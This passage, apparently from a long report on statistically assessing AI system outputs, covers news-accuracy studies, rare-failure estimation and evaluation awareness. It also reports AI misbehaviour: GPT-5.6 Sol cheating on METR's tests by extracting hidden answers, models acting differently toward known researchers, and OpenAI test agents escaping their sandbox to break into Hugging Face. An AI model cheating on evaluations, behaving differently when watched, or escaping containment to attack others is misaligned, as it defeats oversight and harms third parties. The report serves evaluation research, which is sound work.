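| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Inaccuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. One of the worst answers came from Gemini, when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a Daily Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

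The journalists could catch these mistakes because they knew the stories and had time to open the links. Readers would seldom have noticed them. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

### What the 45% describes

The EBU claims more than the study showed when it adds "45% of the time" to the title of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The 45% includes answers whose only significant fault was that they cited no source, and it covers answers to 30 questions, not everything people ask about the news.

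The results depended heavily on which questions were asked. Leaving sourcing problems aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate averaged 44% across the six questions with the highest rates and 15% across the six with the lowest, so the same assistants could have had about three times the rate of significant issues on one set of real questions as on another.

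For 2,709 answers and a rate of 45%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if the answers were a random sample of everything assistants say about the news. But the organisers chose the 30 questions mainly because most of the broadcasters had covered them, and they gave each question equal weight. Having more journalists ask the same questions would shrink the margin without making the result more representative of everyday use.

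The broadcasters also worded their questions unusually. Few people begin a question with "Use Radio France sources", and without that request Gemini might never have found the satire. Many broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from using their websites but lifted those blocks for the test, which may have improved the answers. Assistants are known to struggle with fast-moving stories, and the test probably included fewer of these than real users ask about because the organisers had to fix the questions well in advance. Some of these choices probably raised the error rate and others lowered it, and the study cannot show which effect was larger.

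The broadcasters also have a stake in the findings, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work and worry that assistants are taking their readers. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one company over another, but it could not remove a general hostility to AI. Project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists recorded, which should have removed many false alarms but would have done less to catch problems a journalist had overlooked.

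A fixed set of questions is more useful for comparisons. All four assistants got the same questions, so the results show that Gemini's sourcing was much worse than its rivals' on that set. The BBC had also run an earlier round, and the share of answers with significant issues on the BBC's own questions fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the figure was more than a year out of date. ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before the study came out.

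### Conversations that only the company can read

Neither approach would show how often people tell a chatbot that they want to die. Those conversations are private, and an assessor who makes one up learns only how the chatbot responds.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that about 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

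OpenAI also reported that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These shares are lower than the weekly shares of users because a single such message is enough for a user to be counted that week.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check any of this. Sampling error was probably tiny because the company had so many conversations to draw on. The accuracy of the figures depended mainly on how OpenAI defined an "explicit sign" and how well its software recognised one. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably because such conversations are so rare. Any mistake would carry over into the estimate that Mengesha and colleagues built on these figures.

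To check the estimates, an outside assessor would need OpenAI's definitions and a random sample of conversations, including ones that the software had not flagged, and could then ask clinicians to read them without seeing the software's labels. But the people who wrote those messages did not expect a stranger to read them, and removing their names would not always hide who they were.

### Analysing logs without reading them

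Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has built a tool that reduces this problem. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example used a similar tool on its chatbot's logs.

1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, leaving out personal details. The customer's question about a cold remedy might become "asks whether two medicines are safe together". The tool also records facts such as the language and the number of messages.
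2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups those that lie close together.
3. A model gives each group a title and summary, such as "Questions about combining medicines". The tool discards groups that involve too few people, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
4. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, such as "Medicines" and "Deliveries". An analyst can then look through them and see how large each one is, without reading any conversations.

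Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also compared its groups with the results of Anthropic's safety software, and found some harmless kinds of conversation that the software flagged too often and some harmful kinds that it tended to miss.

An assessor could use the groups as the strata of a *stratified sample*. She would draw outputs at random from each group, then weight each group's results by its share of all outputs. This would let her take more from the groups that worry her without distorting the overall rate.

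In the pharmacy example, 1 reply in 50 is about combining medicines, and 1 in 200 of those is wrong. Suppose the assessor can afford to have a pharmacist check 10,000 replies.

| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Replies about combining medicines | About 200 | 5,000 |
| Other replies | About 9,800 | 5,000 |
| Wrong answers she can expect to find | 1 | 25 |

From the stratified sample, she would estimate that 0.5% of replies about combining medicines are wrong. Those replies make up 2% of the total, so they contribute 1 wrong answer per 10,000 replies overall. A simple random sample would give the same rate on average, but she could easily find no wrong answers, or three. She still needs the 5,000 other replies because she has only assumed that those are safe.

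The pharmacist would have to read actual replies, since Clio groups conversations by topic and a wrong answer about paracetamol would land in the same group as the right ones. Discarding small groups also removes some of the rare conversations an assessor most wants to see. Clio can therefore reduce but not eliminate the need for outsiders to read private conversations. For the rest, the operator could ask users for permission, or remove names and let assessors read the conversations on its own premises.

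The assessor also has to make sure that the tool ran on all of the logs. If the company only sends her a chart, she is in much the same position as someone reading OpenAI's figures. She could choose the questions herself, watch the tool run, and plant invented conversations in the logs to see whether they turn up in the results.

### What a sample has to cover

An assessor who wants to describe a system's outputs as a whole first has to decide whether to measure rates per conversation or per user. Nine people produced a fifth of the abusive requests in the Delft sample, so a rate per conversation gives heavy users more weight than a rate per user, which counts everyone equally. The choice also matters for OpenAI's suicide figures, where the share of users is three times the share of messages.

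Samples should also be stratified by language. Most of the posts that Bouchaud collected from users tagging Grok were in English. If 1 output in 1,000 is in Georgian, a random sample of 20,000 will contain about 20 Georgian outputs, too few to show whether the system works worse in that language. By contrast, each broadcaster asked the same number of questions, whether in Georgian or French. That makes it easier to compare languages, but Georgian counts for far more in the overall 45% than it does in everyday use.

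A company may offer the same model as a free app, a paid app and a service that other businesses build into their products, with different safeguards on each. CCDH sampled only what Grok posted on X, so even a perfect sample would have missed anything generated elsewhere. AI Forensics reported that, outside X, people were using an xAI tool called Grok Imagine to make much more explicit images and videos, including full nudity and sexual acts.

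Sampling can easily miss long conversations. The broadcasters started a new chat for every question, although OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. If an assessor samples whole conversations, one with 300 messages is no more likely to be picked than one with two. Sampling individual replies picks up more from long conversations, but the assessor may have to read 200 earlier messages to judge each reply. On X, for example, users often sexualised a photograph through a series of small changes that each looked harmless on its own.

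She also needs to see everything the system received, including attached files, search results and output from its other software tools. In 28% of the confirmed cases in the Delft study, the user asked Grok to put someone in a particular costume, typically by attaching a picture of it, and the words alone might have seemed innocent. The broadcasters saved the links in each answer because they could not have judged the sourcing without them. A web page can change within hours, so the log should keep a copy of what the assistant read.

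With AI agents, the assessor has to sample actions as well as words. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it sends its user a short message that the job is done, and a random sample of messages would miss a file it deleted along the way. It makes more sense to sample whole tasks, with extra from those where the agent could delete data, spend money or contact other people. The assessor should then check what happened in the systems the agent changed. If the pharmacy's agent orders stock, she would compare its report with the suppliers' invoices and the boxes on the shelves.

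## Rare failures, and models that behave differently when tested

Suppose an assessor picks 3,000 of the pharmacy chatbot's replies at random, checks them all and finds nothing wrong. The margin-of-error formula that worked for Grok's images doesn't work here, because with no failures in the sample it gives a margin of zero, which would imply that the chatbot never fails.

### What a clean sample rules out

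She can ask instead how high the failure rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. If the failure rate is p, each randomly chosen reply has a chance of 1 − p of being fine, and the chance that n independent replies are all fine is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if its chance is below 5%. The highest failure rate that a clean sample leaves open is therefore the one for which

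(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n random outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Outputs checked, all clean | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at 10 million outputs |
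|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

So an assessor who finds no failures in 3,000 replies can't rule out 10,000 failures a day from a large assistant. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the assessor would have to check three days of output and find no failures.

The bound is much looser for any one kind of reply. If 1 reply in 50 is about combining medicines, about 60 of her 3,000 replies are of this kind, and up to 1 in 20 such replies could still be wrong. The rule also assumes that she recognises every failure she reads.

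Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, extra training to compare secret codes without leaking anything to an attacker who times the comparison. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and retrained models typically produced no leaky comparisons. The rule of three puts both failure rates below about 1 in 670, which does not show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had. The paper also cites a published test of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the same rule, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

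### Detectors and false alarms

Nobody can read 30 million replies, so an assessor would probably use software to check them. Suppose a million outputs contain 100 failures, and the software catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

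Only about 1 in 100 flagged outputs is a real failure, so reporting the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about 100.

In principle she can correct for the detector's errors:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right numbers, this correction gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But if she believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate is 11 times too high, and if she believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. The correction works only if she knows the false-alarm rate far more precisely than most tests of a detector could measure it.

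OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Software that wrongly flagged 1 harmless message in 10,000 would produce the same figure even if no message showed such signs.

The assessor could have people read all 10,098 flagged outputs, which would reveal the 99 real failures, but she would still not know how many the detector had missed. If she checked 3,000 unflagged outputs and found no failures, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about 990 among the rest, ten times as many as she had found. A second detector could cut the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, and two AI models may well wrongly flag the same harmless replies.

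### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

A chatbot builds its answer from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one partly at random. The same question can therefore get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's *elicitation probability* as the share of its answers that show a given behaviour, and uses these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

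Most of the risk comes from a few questions with unusually high elicitation probabilities. A test of 1,000 questions will probably miss the worst question in a million, but it does show how quickly the risk rises towards the top of the list. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line:

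ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here n means that one question in n scores at least this high. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

For example, suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time n grows tenfold.

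| One question in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% | Forecast |

Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Anthropic's models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, an AI model wrote 100,000 questions meant to elicit instructions for making it. In most of the experiments, the team measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which they calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other questions.

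The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, but some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A single harmful sentence is a crude measure, because a model could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Estimates of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but the experiment required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or at least a million in total.

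The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as the testers did before it. Attackers who adapt to the model, or customers who find a new use for it, would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. They expect the line to hold for deployments of billions of questions, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

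### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler problem whose correct answers they could find. They gave three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. For each chosen token, they asked how often a model would rank it as the most likely to come next.

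The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source through each model, and chose tokens that the model ranked as most likely between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

One approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the altered distribution, then

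rate = average of p(x) ÷ q(x), with inputs that do not cause the rare output counting as zero

Suppose an input normally comes up once in 100,000 inputs and always causes the failure. The assessor changes the distribution so that this input comes up once in 10. Among 1,000 inputs she sees it about 100 times, and she weights each failure by the input's normal probability divided by its altered one, which is 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.0001. The weighted failures add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

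Wu and Hilton's other approach, *activation extrapolation*, can estimate a failure rate without finding any failures. Before a model chooses a token, it turns the input into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The best version of the method splits each list into a part that strongly affects the chosen token and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, so that 65,000 real inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial lists, and counts how many would produce the token. This gives the right rate only if the two parts vary independently.

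They scored each estimate with a loss:

loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true rate ÷ estimated rate

A perfect estimate scores 0. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token altered separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
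| Importance sampling, tokens altered together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but not very well. An estimator that was always about four times too low, or 11 times too high, would score roughly 1.48.

Even these scores overstate the methods' accuracy. Importance sampling often found no failures and returned zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled every method's estimates using the true rates. An assessor could not do that, because she would not know the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the rescaling. Importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation's estimates were too high.

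Parulekar and Liu added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps, just as a one-in-a-million event might consist of six one-in-ten events in a row. It was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method performed better depended on how heavily they penalised each kind of mistake. Activation extrapolation did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

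### A failure rate and a worst case

Many safety tests look for the worst case instead of measuring how often a model fails. In *red-teaming*, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and the developer then tries to fix the failures they find. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding such an input does not show how often the failure happens. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones because it tried the wrong inputs.

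Estimating the probability of an output can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Finding an input that produces one particular string is computationally infeasible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate because the function behaves as if its output were random.

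A model that rarely gives a harmful answer to a question can also do so much more often when the question is reworded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully roughly once in a million times. When another AI model reworded the question, without trying to trick Phi-4, one of the 25 new versions had an estimated rate of 19%. The overall rate in real use would depend on how many people used the riskier wording.

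Angell and colleagues also asked five models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once using its most likely words, but to 74% at least once when it answered each 10,000 times. An AI judge marked the answers, so some of the increase could be false alarms. Over 10,000 tries per question, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag a safe model at least once on 63% of the questions. The real false-alarm rate was probably lower, since the judge flagged another model, Olmo-3-7B, on only 18% of the questions in the same test.

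If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the assessor needs to know the worst case, because an attacker will look for it. For ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers about paracetamol, she needs to know the error rate, which determines how many customers will be given a wrong answer.

### Newer methods and the access they need

Several teams extended importance sampling to whole answers in 2026. Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model whose activations they have pushed towards harmful answers. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. They tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion, but they used small models and chose artificial events so that they could calculate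 the true rates.

These methods can still go badly wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues tested models on writing secure code. In one task, the altered model never wrote any of the faulty programs they had collected from the real model, and importance sampling estimated the failure rate at about 1% of its true value.

Their own method reduces this problem by measuring how quickly failures become rarer as the alteration gets weaker, and extending that trend to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by plain sampling. One of the other four was about eight times too low. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

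False alarms can distort the estimate even more here than in plain sampling. In the earlier example of importance sampling, each real failure counted as 0.0001. A harmless output that was equally likely before and after the alteration would count as 1, so if the judge wrongly flagged it, it would count as much as 10,000 real failures.

Most of these methods also need more access than outsiders usually get. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues need two versions of the model and the probabilities of all possible next tokens. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and concentrates on partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, but it uses the model's internal activations to identify them. *Rare Event Analysis of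 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, so an outsider could use it through an ordinary API. But when Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

The assessor's results depend on how many outputs she checks and how well she judges them. They would also be misleading if the model behaved differently because she was the one asking.

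In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an experiment on this question. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks while changing only the user's apparent identity. They ran the models in Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's email address, and added a short file with the user's name and job. There were 280 identities in four equal groups:

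- famous people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- famous people outside AI, such as athletes and actors
- invented members of the American public.

The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. Each task had 100 items.

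The average effects were small. When the user was someone famous in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an unknown assessor's work email address might change the results slightly.

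Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own predictions and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more suspicious. Picking the most extreme of 280 people would exaggerate any effect, but the fall in confidence for Askell was nearly eight standard deviations from the results for ordinary users, which is too far to be explained by chance.

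Zhong and colleagues then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for Askell than for ordinary users in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. But the most influential identities differ between models. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the identity of AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift, and Askell's ranked 45th.

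These shifts would hardly change an estimate of how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. They mostly concern models' descriptions of themselves, and Zhong and colleagues saw no obvious harm in them. The greater worry is that the same ability could let a model behave well for safety researchers and worse for everyone else.

An assessor might hope to catch this by reading the model's *reasoning*, the working that many models write before they answer. That used to be more promising. In the tests with Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. In the latest Claude and GPT models the figure was below 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.)

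It is not clear why the remarks disappeared. The effect evidently doesn't depend on them, because the shift in Claude's confidence persisted when Zhong and colleagues switched reasoning off. They could see only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which might leave such remarks out. Training could also have removed the remarks without removing the behaviour. It can change how often models mention being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that awareness of evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model. A model that never mentions the test may therefore still have noticed it.

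### A test score that depended on cheating

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task would take a skilled person, so a model with a time horizon of 11 hours may finish an 11-hour task much faster. The test has more than 100 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

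GPT-5.6 Sol often got its results by exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules of the task, which METR calls cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

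| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The usual rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Any cheating that METR missed counted as success, which would raise the 11.3-hour figure.

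METR, the outside assessor, did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far more capable than its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

OpenAI had given METR unusual access, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without some of its safeguards. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

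METR was partly reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It praised the company for not training the model to keep suspicious remarks out of its reasoning. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating would then be as ambiguous as a fall in incident reports.

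### Watching the model in ordinary use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks assessors should not trust test environments alone. He wants them to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking", Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling of real conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

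A random sample from the pharmacy's logs contains real customers' questions, so the chatbot has no test to recognise. But logs exist only for models already in use, and they show only what users have tried so far. Random sampling would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, however serious. Testers can deliberately ask a dangerous question before anyone else thinks of it.

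The assessor could combine the two by testing an unreleased model on real requests from the logs. The requests would look genuine, although the model might still recognise a simulated ordering system or a fake supplier. After release, she could compare the failure rate in a fresh sample of logs with the rate in the test. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the model had recognised the test, since customers may have started asking for different things. METR argues that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

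### Checking that the public gets the same model

An assessment also provides little information about a product if the company assesses one model and then serves customers another. The company might do this to deceive, but the reason might more often be that it has updated the model or switched to a *quantised* version, which stores the model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run.

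An outsider can check for a switch by comparing answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a *two-sample test*, a standard statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. One simple version works like this:

1. During the assessment, the assessor asks the model a question 100 times and keeps the answers. Suppose 30 of them begin with "No".
2. Later, she asks the public chatbot the same question 100 times, with the same settings. This time 50 answers begin with "No".
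3. She mixes all 200 answers together, deals them at random into two piles of 100, and notes the difference between the piles. She repeats this thousands of times.
4. If the model has not changed, the real difference should look like one of these random ones. Here, fewer than 1% of the random deals would produce a gap of 20 or more, so she concludes that something has changed.

In practice, she would use many questions and compare the whole text of the answers, not just the first word. She should also ask them from an ordinary customer's account, because otherwise the company could send her requests to the model she assessed and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

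*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It tested eight combinations of service and model across three services. On mathematics and science questions, answers from one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official models' answers.

A difference does not show its cause, which could be new hidden instructions instead of a new model. The study also used the usual 5% threshold, at which an assessor who ran 20 comparisons on an unchanged model should expect about one false alarm.

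A pass is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the questions she asked. If an update made the chatbot give a wrong dose once in 10,000 replies, a few hundred answers would almost certainly look the same as before. She also needs reference answers she can trust. If the company supplies them, she can learn only that the public chatbot matches whatever model produced them.

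## An outside investigation of an incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. The researchers had to work out what had happened in a single case rather than estimate a failure rate from a sample of outputs, and OpenAI held nearly all the evidence.

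### Who knew what, and when

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

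The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage find signs of a break-in on an internal server and take it offline |
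| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to agents' activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
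| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face already suspected an AI agent acting on its own but did not know whose it was. OpenAI's monitoring never flagged the attack. The alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, was about something else the agents were doing. While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

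OpenAI's internal incident channel carried warnings before the attack, but nobody who received them recognised how serious they were. Staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times. In June they let the test continue, and in July they repaired the server and resumed testing. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response missed the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

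The public learned the details slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists two days after the company's announcement that it was still trying to understand what had happened. Neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.

### Seven questions about the agents

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they were to answer:

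1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included, and the answer was at least partly yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

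OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model had first gained administrator access to the internal server on 26 June, but the researchers had no remit to check this. The end date has better support, because Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on 13 July and the agents' transcripts are consistent with that. In practice, nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

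These dates excluded the first message boards, which agents had set up in May, and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The agreement also ruled out several subjects:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
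- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

None of the seven questions covers why OpenAI's staff missed the warnings. An examiner who investigates hospitals from outside would want to know why the staff on call on 27 June thought the test could continue, who approved the restart on 7 July, and what each of them had been told. Wijk and colleagues could describe the agents' behavior in detail, but they had agreed not to judge OpenAI's conduct.

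### What the return visits changed

The researchers were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them more to work with on each visit.

| | 30–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | About 80, later about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Entries from the message board | About 150,000, with all 1.2 million arriving late on the last day | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
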